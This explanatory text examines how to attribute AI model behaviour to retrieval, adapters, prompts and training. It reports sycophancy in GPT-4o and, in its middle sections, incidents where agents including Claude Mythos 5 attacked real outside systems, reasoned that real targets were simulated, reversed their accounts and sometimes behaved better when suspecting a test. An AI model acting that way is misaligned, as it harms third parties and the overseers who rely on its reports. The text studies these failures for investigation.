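Their results only partly support the earlier finding about safe documents. Compared with no documents, related documents clearly raised the rate of harmful answers only for Qwen. The rate was slightly higher for Phi and about the same or lower for Gemma, Llama and Ministral. The earlier study compared no documents with safe, mostly relevant ones, which combines the first two steps. These steps have opposite signs for all five models in the table above, so their sum could easily be positive or negative. The choice of questions may also matter,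 since Indira Saravanan and Fraser built theirs around specific facts in Wikipedia articles, and a model may be unable to recall those facts without documents.

In one example, harmless documents led Qwen to give a harmful answer. Asked how to disperse a chemical agent, Qwen refused when it had no documents. With related documents, it wrote that they lacked the information but listed the steps anyway. With random documents, it wrote only that they lacked the information. The steps came from Qwen's weights, but it gave them only when the documents were on a related subject. Searching those documents would find no passage that supports the answer, although removing them would have prevented it.

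### Refusing and having nothing to say

Indira Saravanan and Fraser conclude that a long context alone does not make models unsafe, because random documents produced the safest answers. However, many of those answers were refusals for lack of information. When asked about a method of causing fatal car accidents, Phi-4 refused on safety grounds if it had no documents, but with random documents about gardening it replied that they did not mention the method. A long context might still have weakened the effect of safety training, but this would not have been visible because the model had found nothing to report.

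The same problem makes Gemma-7B look safe in the earlier study. Its unsafe rate fell from 3.4% without retrieval to 2.2% with safe documents, but it also refused 22.2% of harmless questions whose answers were in the retrieved paragraphs. An and colleagues attribute its apparent safety to poor reading comprehension. An investigator should therefore record why a model refused and check that it can answer harmless questions from the same kind of documents.

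The share of answers flagged also depends on the judge. The three judges in *RAG-Safety-Bench* flagged similar shares overall, but for questions about financial crimes, one flagged 0.8% of answers and another flagged 23.0%. An and colleagues used a single judge for their answers, so their comparisons between conditions are probably more reliable than the rates themselves.

### Redundancy and synergy

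An adapter and retrieval that both supply knowledge may improve the same answers or different ones. If both help, they are redundant when their joint gain in accuracy is less than the sum of their separate gains (a negative interaction), and synergistic when it is greater (a positive interaction). The retrieval changes that Levy and colleagues combined were partly redundant in this sense.

Redundancy does not prove that the adapter and the documents contain the same knowledge. Suppose the adapter corrects a fraction a of the original model's mistakes, the documents correct a fraction r, and neither spoils a right answer. If their corrections are independent, together they correct

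a + r − ar,

which is less than a + r. Some overlap is therefore expected even from unrelated sources, because nobody can correct the same mistake twice.

In *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch*, Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026) tested all four combinations with more than one kind of adapter. They trained LoRA adapters on multiple-choice questions in law, health, economics and psychology. Some training examples contained only the question, while others also included eight one-sentence documents supporting the correct answer. The table gives Qwen3-4B's average percentage accuracy on new questions. "Misleading" documents are those that supported a wrong answer.

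| Adapter | No documents | Supporting documents | Misleading documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0 | 82.2 | 34.6 |
| Trained without documents | 55.8 | 81.3 | 40.0 |
| Trained with relevant documents | 49.1 | 87.8 | 22.3 |

The adapter trained without documents adds 5.8 points by itself but nothing when the supporting documents are present. Its interaction with them is −6.7 points. If the adapter and the documents corrected errors independently, accuracy would be about 84%. It is 81.3%, so they correct more of the same errors than they would if they were independent.

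The adapter trained with documents has an interaction of +6.5 points with retrieval. It doesn't help without documents but adds 5.6 points when they are present. The model seems to have learned how to use documents, rather than learning facts about law or health. Both interactions keep their signs when measured in log-odds.

The synergy appears at all five model sizes, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, with interactions between 6 and 13 points. The negative interaction is less consistent, shrinking from 20 points in the smallest model to almost nothing in the largest. In the smallest model, the adapter trained without documents also lowers accuracy from 60.7% to 49.7% when supporting documents are provided. This drop is interference, because an adapter that only duplicated the documents' knowledge would have left accuracy unchanged.

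### Why the training format matters

Uzunoglu and colleagues explain the pattern by noting that a model can reduce its training loss either by storing information in its weights or by reading it from the context. Let Iₖ(ρ) be the least information about a task that the weights must contain to keep the expected error at or below ρ, when the model reads a context of length k. For any longer context m,

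Iₘ(ρ) ≤ Iₖ(ρ),

because a model with the longer context could ignore the extra text and do equally well. The inequality shows only that the weights can contain less, so whether they do is a question for experiments.

The researchers therefore trained adapters on only one type of layer at a time. Attention layers carry information from one part of the text to another, while feed-forward layers are often associated with stored facts. Compared with training only the feed-forward layers of Qwen3-4B, training only the attention layers gave accuracy 2.2 points higher with supporting documents but 12.0 points lower with misleading ones. *Instruction Tuning with and without Context* likewise found that models trained with context relied less on knowledge in their weights and more on the supplied text.

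The contractor's training format could therefore affect how much the outdated page matters. If the old chats included the policy pages that staff were reading, the adapter may have learned to follow whatever page it is given. If the chats didn't include those pages, the adapter had to learn the refund terms from the chats.

### How much real retrieval adds

Real searches seldom return eight sentences written to support the right answer. *Domain Fine-Tuning vs. Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026) also tested all four combinations of tuning and retrieval, using general and medically tuned models with 4 billion parameters and a search over textbook-style material. The tuned model did significantly better, but retrieval did not significantly help either model. The search may have returned passages of little use, so the result does not show that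 either model already knew what was in the textbooks.

In *Analyzing Quality-Latency-Resource Trade-Offs in a Technical Documentation RAG Assistant Using LoRA Adaptation*, Palnikov and Gavrilova (2026) studied an assistant that answers questions about Kubernetes, a system for managing software. They compared 20 LoRA adapters with two untuned Llama models on 785 test questions, under five kinds of retrieval and two prompts. They scored each answer from 0 to 1 by its overlap with the correct answer. The best adapter for the 3-billion-parameter model raised its score from 0.542 to 0.597 in the main set-up, and the best for the 8-billion-parameter model raised its score from 0.595 to 0.617.

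These gains varied little across the ten set-ups, but that is weaker evidence of their robustness than it appears. With the neutral prompt, each of the larger model's ten adapters scores the same to three decimal places under all five kinds of retrieval. Each adapter's memory use also stays the same, while the untuned model's scores and memory use change. The simplest explanation is that the adapter runs used the same retrieved passages every time. If so, the experiment did not test whether the adapters' gains depend on the kind of retrieval.

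Every set-up also includes some retrieval, so the study measures what an adapter adds to a system that already retrieves documents. Without a run of the adapter alone, nobody can calculate the interaction between retrieval and tuning, or tell whether the adapter learned facts about Kubernetes or became better at using the retrieved documentation.

### When the page contradicts the weights

Researchers can find out which source a model follows by giving it a document that contradicts what it learned in training. In *Context-Parametric Inversion*, Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024) ran this test repeatedly during instruction tuning (supervised fine-tuning on instructions with example answers). Their tests included altered biographies of real people, passages about fictional world events and instructions to end a famous quotation with the wrong word.

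Instruction tuning first made Llama 2 7B follow the supplied text more often, then less often. The model followed the text about 30% of the time before tuning and 60% early in tuning. The rate then fell to about 35%, although the model's scores on standard benchmarks were still rising. Other models and tuning datasets showed the same rise and fall. An investigator who compared only the first and last checkpoints would see a gain of about 5 points and miss the much larger rise and fall between them.

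Goyal and colleagues trace the fall to training examples in which the text repeats facts already stored in the model's weights. The model needs a passage to answer that Emmy plays the violin, but it can answer the same question about Einstein from its weights. Early in training, examples like Emmy's have the higher loss, so they dominate the updates and train the model to use the passage. Once the model does this, examples like Einstein's have more influence, and the model can reduce their loss further by relying on its weights. Keeping only examples that came with a passage did not prevent the fall, nor did instructing the model to prioritise the text, and changes to the training data helped only partly.

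The format of the prompt may also contribute. *On the Loss of Context Awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2025) reports that tuned models became worse at using supplied text when the prompt was in the chat template. An earlier version of the paper (2024) reports that few instructions in common tuning datasets depend on such text. Marking the ones that do with a special token during tuning taught models to pay more attention to the text whenever the token was present.

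In *Rewired or Gated?*, Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026) compared three base models with their instruction-tuned versions. They presented each false fact either in one short sentence, such as "Lionel Messi plays the sport of basketball", or in a longer passage with invented supporting details. The table shows how often the models followed the false text, in percent.

| Model | Short, base | Short, tuned | Longer, base | Longer, tuned |
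|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 67.5 | 26.3 | 98.3 | 95.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 64.5 | 22.0 | 100.0 | 87.8 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 87.0 | 36.9 | 99.7 | 99.2 |

Pandere and colleagues conclude that the scepticism added by tuning disappears when the false claim comes with apparent evidence. The effect nearly disappears in percentage points for Llama and Gemma, partly because the rates of following the text are near 100% and have little room to differ. For Llama, tuning multiplies the odds of not following the text by about 5.8 for short sentences and 2.8 for longer passages. Tuning therefore still makes Llama more sceptical of the longer passages, but the added scepticism rarely changes its answer.

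They also looked for the attention heads, small units within the attention layers, that most affected whether a model relied on the text or its weights. Largely the same heads mattered before and after tuning. Switching off the five heads that most favoured the text made the base models follow it 31 to 83 percentage points less often, while switching off five random heads in late layers had almost no effect. Tuning therefore seems to have adjusted an existing mechanism instead of building a new one. The experiment can't show whether supervised fine-tuning or preference training made the adjustment, because it compares only the base models with the finished ones.

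Larger commercial models can be much less sceptical of a short false statement. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, placed one before each of 450 factual questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed it 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. The rates fell to 85.1% and 84.0% when the models had first given their own answers and were then told that a new source disagreed. Asking models to use their own knowledge lowered the rate to between 6% and 71% across five models, while asking them to use only the document kept it near 100%. A line in the system prompt could therefore determine whether a model answers from a retrieved page or from its weights.

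The models were less likely to abandon an answer they had committed to if it concerned a well-known subject. Jeripity Venkata measured how well known a subject was by its Wikipedia page views, which are only a rough guide to how often a fact appeared in training. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) notes that earlier studies estimated the strength of a model's prior knowledge instead of controlling it. In its own experiments, contrary evidence swayed the model more on rules it had seen more often in training.

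The shop could test whether its assistant follows the page or the adapter by replacing the outdated page with today's policy, which contradicts what the adapter learned. If the assistant then promised refunds under the old terms only with the adapter on, the adapter would be overriding the page, and updating the shop's documents would not be enough to stop the promises.

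## What developers' investigations of deployed models have found

The shop can run that test because it controls its own documents and adapter. The developer of a large model can also look up the rewards it used in training and compare replies across millions of conversations. But the developer's investigations, like the shop's, tend to start when somebody notices an odd reply.

### The goblins

In November 2025, after OpenAI released GPT-5.1, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI began checking the model's verbal habits, and a safety researcher who had seen a few "goblins" and "gremlins" asked for those words to be included. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and "gremlin" by 52%. These increases did not seem alarming until GPT-5.4 showed an even bigger one.

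OpenAI's traffic data linked mentions of "goblin" to Nerdy, an optional persona whose system prompt asked for a playful, enthusiastic mentor. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of mentions of "goblin", so its responses contained, on average, nearly 80 times as many mentions as other responses. This is evidence against the explanation that the words had simply become popular online, because an internet trend should have spread more evenly across personas.

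The split suggested that the prompt was responsible, but it couldn't isolate the effect of the prompt's wording. People who choose a persona called Nerdy may ask more questions about fantasy games. OpenAI had also trained its models to adopt this persona, using a reward that applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, so the high rate could have come from that training or from the wording.

OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers that the model had written to the same task during reinforcement learning, some with creature words and some without. In 76.2% of the datasets, the Nerdy reward tended to be higher for answers with creature words. Because the answers were to the same task, the difference can't have come from tasks that both prompt mentions of goblins and get high scores. But answers that mention goblins may also be more playful throughout, and the playfulness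 may have raised their scores. Replacing only the creature word and scoring the answer again would separate the two effects. The distinction matters less for explaining how the habit grew, because reinforcement learning makes the whole of a high-scoring answer more likely, including words that didn't raise its score.

The model also mentioned goblins without the Nerdy prompt, so OpenAI tracked how often it did so during training, both with and without the prompt. The two rates rose by nearly the same proportion. For rare words, this means the log-odds also rose by nearly the same amount, so training and the prompt barely interacted on the log-odds scale.

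The reward applied only under the Nerdy prompt, but training strengthened the habit whether or not that prompt was present. Dubiński and colleagues, by contrast, often found that bad behaviour appeared only with the prompts used in tuning.

The Nerdy persona's prompt explains why most mentions of goblins appeared in that persona's replies, but not why they became more common everywhere. After OpenAI retired the persona in mid-March 2026, mentions fell in GPT-5.4 Thinking's replies. GPT-5.5 never had the persona, yet it showed another increase over GPT-5.4. Nobody could have found the source by ablating GPT-5.5's prompt, because it did not contain the persona's instructions.

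OpenAI removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. OpenAI added a line to the Codex prompt to discourage the habit. It also published a command that starts Codex without that line, so any user can run the ablation. If Codex starts mentioning goblins again, the user can conclude that the line was suppressing the habit, but not what caused it.

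OpenAI's account of how the habit spread is less well supported. It describes a loop in which a reward favours a playful style, some of the rewarded answers contain goblins, and those answers are then used for supervised fine-tuning, which makes the next model more likely to use the word. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples containing goblins and gremlins. Further investigation found that mentioning raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become a habit, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate. But finding the words in the data doesn't show how much of the increase came from reusing the answers and how much from reinforcement learning generalising beyond the prompt. Separating the two would require retraining with the reward but without the reused answers, and OpenAI reports no such run.

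### Flattery in GPT-4o

OpenAI had less evidence to work with a year earlier, when an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT noticeably sycophantic. The company finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025. By Sunday 27 April, it could see that the model was flattering users, encouraging impulsive decisions and fuelling anger. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the harm and began restoring the previous model on Monday.

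The previous model gave more balanced answers, so something in the update was responsible. OpenAI's first statement, which the forum thread *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes, gave a single cause, that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Three days later, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explained that the update had combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial by itself, but together they may have made the model more sycophantic. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

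The evidence does not establish that the changes interacted, although this description suggests it. OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy at the time, and the separate tests showed that each change improved other measures, so any one of them could have made the model much more sycophantic without anyone noticing. The new reward is an obvious candidate, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

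Even when there is a real tipping point, the rewards may interact on some scales but not others. The formula for ideal preference training sums rewards inside the exponent, so their effects on the log-odds add. Suppose the original model is equally likely to flatter or be candid, the primary reward lowers the log-odds of flattery by 2, and each of three new signals raises them by 1.

| New signals | Rate of flattery |
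|---|---|
| None | 12% |
| One | 27% |
| Two | 50% |
| All three | 73% |

Each signal alone adds 15 percentage points, but all three together add 61, more than the 45 expected from summing their separate effects. Finding out what happened in GPT-4o would require training models with different subsets of the changes and testing each for sycophancy.

User memories, which ChatGPT inserts into the context, are much easier to test. OpenAI saw cases in which these memories made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that they did so broadly. Running the same conversations with memory on and off, under the old and new models, would show whether the update had made the model more sensitive to memories.

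OpenAI says it released the update because its offline tests looked good and a small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the users. The user trial relied partly on thumbs-up ratings and users' preferences, so a model that had learned to win approval by flattery would do well on it.

### Three changes that looked like one decline

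In early March 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, began reporting a decline in quality that Anthropic couldn't reproduce. At first, the complaints were hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company quickly confirmed that its API, through which other programs use the same models, was unaffected. This suggested that the cause was in the software around the model rather than the model itself, and the investigators eventually found three separate changes there.

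| Change | In force (2026) | Models affected |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Bug that kept deleting earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Line in the system prompt limiting length | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

Only the first two overlapped, for twelve days, and none of the three was in force between 10 and 16 April. But they affected different groups of users at different times, so the complaints together suggested a broad, inconsistent decline.

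Anthropic had made the first change deliberately. Users had complained that the model sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen, and internal tests showed that medium effort was much faster and only slightly less capable. The company reversed the change when users said they preferred the extra capability.

The second change, meant to save money, was supposed to delete the model's old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Instead, the program deleted all but the latest block of reasoning on every later turn, so the model continued without a record of why it had made its earlier choices. Users saw it forget things, repeat itself and choose odd tools. Two unrelated experiments, one on Anthropic's internal servers and one that changed how the program displayed reasoning, hid the bug from the investigators. The investigators had been testing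 a slightly different configuration from the one customers used, and they took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

The third change was a line in the system prompt telling the model to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final replies to 100 words unless the task needed more. Anthropic had found no loss of quality in several weeks of testing. During the investigation, it removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests. One test showed a 3% drop with this line for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the company removed it.

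Removing the line was a sensible precaution, but the 3% figure is weak evidence about the size of its effect. It comes from one of several tests, and a search across many tests and lines will turn up some drops by chance. Anthropic doesn't report how many tasks the test contained. If it had 500 tasks and a success rate of 70%, the difference between two independent runs would have a standard error of about 3 points. The drop appeared in two models, which makes a chance result less likely, though both were tested on the same tasks. Anthropic also writes that the line hurt quality "in combination with other prompt changes". Removing one line at a time can't show whether this line would have been harmless without those changes.

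The post does not divide the complaints among the three causes, though the staggered dates might have helped with this. The deletion bug affected only sessions that had been idle for an hour, so Anthropic could have compared these with uninterrupted sessions before and after 26 March. It could also have compared users who had chosen high effort themselves, whom the new default would not have affected, with those who had not. Both comparisons would be weaker than an experiment, because people who leave sessions open or change the settings may do different kinds of work.

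### Replaying an agent with different evidence

A long agent run is harder to explain because every action becomes part of the context for the next. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during tests of their hacking ability. The models' instructions stated that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 took nearly 1,900 actions, some of them harmful to outside parties.

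Anthropic originally explained the incidents by saying the models seemed to believe their targets were part of the exercise. It based this explanation on the models' chains of thought, the reasoning they write between actions. Mythos 5 repeatedly called the internet simulated in its chain of thought. Anthropic now says it should not have drawn such a strong conclusion about what the model believed from what the model wrote.

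To test whether Mythos 5 had made an honest mistake because the evidence was ambiguous, Anthropic showed each output the model had received to a fresh copy, without the earlier transcript, and asked whether it came from a real system. The fresh copies judged 79% of the outputs to be evidence of a real system, whereas the original model had clearly read the evidence that way in only 1% of cases. The evidence was good enough to identify a real system, so something in the long context must have changed how the model interpreted it. The comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because the fresh copies were asked directly whether the system was real, while the original model did not address the question in 27% of cases.

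Another possible explanation is that the model thought the internet was simulated. If so, evidence that it was real should have changed the model's actions. Anthropic edited the transcript at the point where the model was about to commit to its harmful plan, then let it continue for five turns. Adding evidence that the target was real raised the share of replays in which the model noted that it might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the test environment stayed at about 45%. When Anthropic edited the transcript at an earlier point, the latter share ranged from 74% to 89% across different kinds of evidence, and the evidence again had no significant effect.

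The edits therefore affected the model's writing far more than its actions. However, a model might note that a target may be real while still thinking it unlikely. When Anthropic asked after the replays whether the model's actions might affect real people or systems, the share of answers acknowledging this rose only from 10% to 17%, with wide and overlapping error bars. But when a much blunter edit stated that the host was on the public internet, the model never carried out its original plan, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

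The model's answers about its own conduct were also inconsistent. When it acknowledged some chance of real harm, Anthropic asked why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases, it reversed its answer and insisted that everything was simulated. It stopped or reduced its actions in only 7% of them.

Replays of a second incident suggested a different relationship between reasoning and action. An internal research model had attacked outside systems, then stopped, apparently showing good judgement, when it recognised the name of a real company. However, when Anthropic replayed the transcript from that point for up to ten actions, the model stopped in only 5.5% of replays. Anthropic then wrote the beginning of the model's next piece of reasoning for it.

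| Start of the model's reasoning | Replays in which it stopped |
|---|---|
| Left to the model | 5.5% |
| Neutral statement | 14% |
| Statement that the target is real | 100% |
| Statement that the target is simulated | 0% |

The reasoning clearly can control this model's actions. But the experiment forces a firm conclusion on the model, which is a stronger intervention than giving it evidence and leaving the conclusion open. The neutral statement, used as a control, suggests that writing any reasoning for the model may have a small effect of its own.

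The instructions also affected the model's behaviour. Anthropic replayed the incident with an added rule that the model could end the task without penalty if the test environment had failed. When the replay started shortly after the original target had shut down, the model gave up within four turns every time. When it started later, while the model was considering whether the internet was real, the model gave up within ten turns only 40% of the time. The lack of a way to quit therefore seems to have contributed to the incident, even though the original prompt did not instruct the model to attack outsiders.

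### The momentum of earlier actions

Anthropic suspected that Mythos 5 was continuing largely because it had already started. At points in the transcript close to harmful actions, Anthropic inserted a user message reminding the model to deal only with the systems named in its task. The table shows how often the model stopped, by the number of its own turns between the reminder and the action.

| Turns after the reminder | Replays in which the model stopped |
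|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect" and saw the same pattern in the other two incidents it studied in depth. The reminder works, and works much better when it is the last thing the model reads.

Momentum is only one explanation for the difference. Moving the reminder earlier also puts more text after it, and models may give less weight to older instructions regardless of what follows. If the turns after the reminder are the recorded ones, which the model wrote without seeing any reminder, they also make it look as though the model read the instruction and ignored it. Anthropic could separate these explanations by placing the same amount of unrelated text after the reminder, or by letting the model write every turn that follows it.

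Whatever the mechanism, a model's earlier output separately influences what it does next. For example, the shop's assistant might promise a refund in its second message and repeat the promise in its fifth. If the shop deleted the outdated page and regenerated only the fifth message, the earlier promise would still be in the context. The assistant might repeat it, and the page would seem to have had no effect. To measure the page's full effect, the shop would need to remove it before the first promise and regenerate every message from that point on, simulating the customer's replies.

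### Looking for a cause in training

The replays show which changes to the context would have stopped Mythos 5, but not why its weights made it behave this way. The model had a habit of reading evidence in whatever way allowed the task to continue. Anthropic looked for the origin of this biased reasoning in production models and training data going back to the Claude 4 series, and found no single root cause.

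The company found examples of biased reasoning in transcripts from reinforcement learning. These examples did not become more common during training, which suggests that the training tasks were not directly rewarding biased reasoning. But it could also mean that the biased reasoning came from an earlier stage and that reinforcement learning did not remove it. Training-data attribution might help trace its origin, though the most convincing tests of the method so far have involved much smaller models.

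Adding more alignment training to the reinforcement learning stage reduced biased reasoning on a new test. Anthropic thinks this may partly explain why its later models reason this way less often. The result is good evidence that the extra training helps, but it doesn't show that too little alignment training caused the problem, since extra training can suppress a behaviour whatever its source.

### The AI Security Institute's own incident

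The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar incident in July 2026. During another test of hacking ability, some agents took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* found such actions in 10 of the 122 runs, which used seven models in total. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), nine of the 10 were among the 43 runs that used Mythos 5. The other was among the 35 that used GPT-5.6 Sol.

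These counts suggest that the choice of model mattered, but the runs were not independent. One agent left messages and accounts online that later agents found and used, so its run may have made misconduct in later runs more likely.

AISI also considered its test set-up, in which it had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. Because this was the standard set-up, comparing the runs can't show how much either choice contributed, although the actions would have been impossible without internet access. An error in the instructions did vary between runs, and in some it led the agent to think that no permitted solution existed. AISI thinks that near-impossible tasks make models more likely to break rules, but some agents also broke them when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly. The misconduct therefore didn't depend on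 the error, though the error may have made it more common.

AISI then ran its own replays, described in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). The researchers started from the summary that a long-running agent writes to replace the earlier transcript when its context is nearly full. They added up to 16 clarifications to this summary, indicating, for example, that the target was a real person unconnected with the test. They then either let the model continue for up to 50 turns, while another program simulated the responses of outside systems, or asked it directly about the situation.

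Given about four factual clarifications, Mythos 5 said more often than not that continuing would be harmful and outside the task's scope. But it still continued in all 25 replays when given all 16 clarifications. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25. The instruction therefore changed its behaviour far more than the facts did, which fits Anthropic's finding that a fresh reminder usually stopped the model while evidence about its surroundings did not.

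The original summary contained words such as "persona" and "sim", which wrongly described real people as simulated. The researchers replaced these words with neutral wording in all their experiments. The experiments therefore show that the model would continue without those words, but not how much the words contributed to the real incident. A replay with the original wording would have been a useful comparison.

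Most of the other models tested also sometimes continued after saying, when asked in a replay, that a real person would be harmed. But when the researchers asked only whether the target was a real person, the mismatch between the models' answers and their actions was clear in just Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. An attribution that relies on asking a model what it knows may therefore depend on the wording of the question.

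Järviniemi and colleagues call Mythos 5's reasoning "motivated". They identified 15 kinds of invalid argument in the models' answers, all of which supported the view that the target was simulated. In 90% of its answers, for example, Mythos 5 treated a settings file for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the project's owner was not human, although many human programmers use such assistants. It made more of these arguments than some less capable Claude models did, so lack of ability is a poor explanation for them. The researchers suspect that training favoured reasoning that lets a model finish its task. They call their evidence for this relatively indirect, because they had no access to the details of the training.

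The team tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios to see whether the problem went beyond one transcript. The table shows how often each model attempted the final stage of an unauthorised attack, and the main reason that appeared in its reasoning when it did not.

| Model | Attempted the final stage | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
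| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 attacked at the same rate, apparently for different reasons. If practical obstacles were the main thing holding GPT-5.5 back, it might attack more often when attacking is easier. Opus 4.8's rate may also understate how often it would attack, because it ran out of context in most of its runs.

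The newer Claude models did much better than Mythos 5. The simplest explanation is that Anthropic had improved their training, but the models may also have behaved well partly because they suspected that the scenario was a test of alignment. They were much more likely to suspect this than Mythos 5, which considered the possibility in only 2% of its runs. Järviniemi and colleagues could not separate the two explanations. GPT-6 Astra's 32% may not predict what it would do on the real internet, because in 89% of its runs it correctly stated that the results of its actions were fabricated.

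## When removing an intervention gives the wrong answer

Nearly every test so far has relied on removing something from the configuration, running the model again and seeing what changes. This can hide the effect of an important intervention or make an irrelevant one look important.

### Either one would have been enough

Suppose the shop's manager had pasted the old refund terms into the system prompt, and the adapter had learned the same terms from the old chats. The server always picks the most likely token. For one customer's question, the assistant promises a refund if either the pasted terms or the adapter is present, and refuses if both are absent. Removing only the terms or only the adapter doesn't change the answer, so by the but-for test neither caused the promise.

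The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a definition of "actual cause" that handles such cases. It describes a situation with variables and equations. Here P is 1 if the prompt contains the terms, A is 1 if the adapter is on, and F is 1 if the assistant promises a refund, so F = max(P, A). *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) compares three versions of the definition, all of which keep the but-for test but let the investigator fix other variables before applying it.

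The two older versions of the definition let the investigator, within limits, set other variables to values they did not actually have. With the adapter off, the promise depends on the pasted terms, so the terms are a cause. By the same argument, the adapter is also a cause. The modified version lets the investigator hold variables only at their actual values. The adapter was on, and while it is held on, the model makes the promise with or without the terms. The promise stops only if both are changed, so the cause is the pair, and the adapter and the terms are each part of it.

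In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern define a factor's degree of responsibility as 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on that factor. The table compares these answers with the Shapley value. In each pair of numbers, the first is for the terms and the second is for the adapter.

| Situation | Effect of removing the terms | Modified definition | Responsibility | Shapley value |
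|---|---|---|---|---|
| The promise needs both | Promise stops | Each is a cause | 1 and 1 | ½ and ½ |
| Either is enough | None | The pair is the cause | ½ and ½ | ½ and ½ |
| The assistant copies the terms, but the adapter would have supplied them | None | Only the terms | ½ and 0 | ½ and ½ |

The last row follows a standard example in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock breaks it, and Billy's would have done so a moment later. To identify Suzy's throw as the cause, the causal model needs a variable for whether Billy's rock hit the bottle. The shop example needs a variable for whether the assistant took the terms from its weights. The assistant didn't, so we hold that variable at 0, remove the pasted terms, and the promise disappears. The Shapley value can't distinguish the last two rows because it is computed only from the outcomes of the four combinations, which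 are the same in both rows.

The verdict therefore depends on which variables the investigator includes. Halpern shows that adding one variable can change the verdict from two equal causes to one. The contractor could add a variable B for "the adapter produced the promise without the pasted terms" and write F = max(P, B). Since B was actually 0, only the manager's terms now count as a cause under the definition. Halpern considers this a feature, because the variables express what we care about. In a dispute over money, it also lets each side choose variables that favour it, so the two sides should agree on the variables first. Someone must also establish where the assistant got the terms, and the best available evidence is a probe like Brink and colleagues', which is only correlational.

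Chockler and Halpern distinguish blame from responsibility, defining blame as the degree of responsibility an agent should have expected, given what the agent knew or ought to have known. In a firing squad of ten where only one rifle is loaded and nobody knows which, the marksman with the loaded rifle has responsibility 1 and the others 0, but each has blame 1/10. If the contractor had good reason to think there was only a 10% chance that the shop had cancelled the old terms, his blame for a forbidden promise is at most 0.1.

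To find out which situation it is in, the shop should remove both interventions and then restore each alone. This distinguishes the first row from the other two. With more interventions, it can look for the smallest sets whose removal stops the promise. Zhang and colleagues note that researchers have mostly applied such definitions to small problems whose outcomes they can list. The shop could list the outcomes for four interventions, but not for the thousands of updates in a training run.

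### What counts as switched off

An intervention's effect is measured against a specified alternative, but removing the intervention may produce a different one. Some Qwen models' chat templates insert a default system prompt whenever a request has none. In Nief and colleagues' experiment, a model tuned with that default prompt mentioned wolves about four times as often with it as with an empty one. An investigator who deleted a custom system prompt without checking for a default could therefore badly overestimate how often the model mentions wolves with no system prompt. Investigators can avoid this error by inspecting the exact text that reaches the model.

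Emptying the retrieval slot can also mislead. If the prompt still tells the assistant to answer from the documents below, and there are none, the assistant may reply that it has no information. The forbidden promises would then disappear, and the shop would attribute all of them to the outdated page. In Indira Saravanan and Fraser's results for Qwen-2.5-7B, the effect of documents containing the harmful answer ranges from 66 to 81 points, depending on whether they are compared with related documents, no documents or random ones. The shop should try at least an unrelated page of the same length, today's policy page, and a prompt with both the slot and its instruction removed.

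For preference training, the tempting shortcut is to attach the current adapter to an earlier checkpoint. Let W₀ be the weights before preference training and W₁ the weights after it. The shortcut gives

W₀ + (α/r)BA = [W₁ + (α/r)BA] − (W₁ − W₀),

which is the deployed model with the whole preference-training change subtracted. As the one-weight example showed, subtraction can overstate a stage's effect. The better comparison is a retrained adapter, as in the shop's table of rates, preferably trained several times. If that costs too much, the investigator should describe the combination as a hybrid and not as the assistant without preference training.

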